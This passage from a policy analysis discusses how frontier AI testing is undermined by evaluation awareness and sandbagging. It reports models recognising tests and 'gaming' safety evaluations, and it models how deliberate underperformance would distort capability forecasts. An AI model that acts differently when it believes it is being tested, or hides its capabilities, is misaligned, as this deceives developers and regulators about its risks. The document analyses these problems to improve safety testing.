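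A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it by examining their internal activity for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior, and without that estimate nobody knows how much to correct the results.

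Models from more than one company recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. At that speed, a correction based on last year's models could be badly out of date.

Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, such as whether they follow rules, rather than what they can do. A capability test would give a falsely low result if a model recognized it and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. None of these findings shows a model hiding a dangerous ability in this way. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and might recognize tests more often.

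Sandbagging would distort forecasts as well as individual results. In a made-up example, true ability doubles every four months, but over a year models go from showing all of their ability in tests to showing half. Measured ability then grows fourfold instead of eightfold, so it appears to double every six months. A developer who wants a year's warning would therefore set the warning level at a quarter of the threshold. By the time a model showing half its ability appears to reach that level, its true ability is already half the threshold, which leaves four months instead of twelve (our calculations).

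### Testing more often

Developers can reply that they don't need long forecasts if they test often enough. OpenAI's framework relies on what The Decoder calls scalable tests, presumably automated ones that are easy to repeat on each new model. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend tracking several indicators in real time. The table shows how much frequent testing helps if safeguards take six months to prepare. The last column uses a doubling time close to the 89 days that METR measured for the period since 2024.

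| Interval between tests | Margin, seven-month doubling | Margin, four-month doubling | Margin, three-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 1 month | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Constant testing | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Testing monthly instead of every six months reduces the margin considerably, especially when progress is fast (our calculations). But even constant testing can't bring it down to 1, because the safeguards still take six months to prepare, and the developer has to forecast that far ahead.

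Testing more often also doesn't fix flaws in the tests. A saturated benchmark is still too easy when it is run every week, and a model that recognizes a test can presumably recognize it again. Anthropic's experience with three-month intervals suggests that faster testing can mean weaker elicitation, although automation may have reduced that problem since.

Tests before release come too late for risks that arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. This is presumably why Anthropic's policy now covers some unreleased models.

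If developers prepare safeguards in advance, they can switch them on almost immediately, so the margin only has to cover the time between tests. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5, so it didn't have to be certain how close the new model was to the higher threshold. It also chose a "wider safety margin" for its cybersecurity filters, which meant blocking some harmless requests.

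A developer's safeguards protect only against misuse of its own models. People can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

A frontier model's test result gives hospitals, banks and software companies a fairly good forecast of what anyone will be able to download within a few months. An organization that needs six months to repair its systems could be ready a month early if downloadable models take seven months to catch up, but two months late if they take four.
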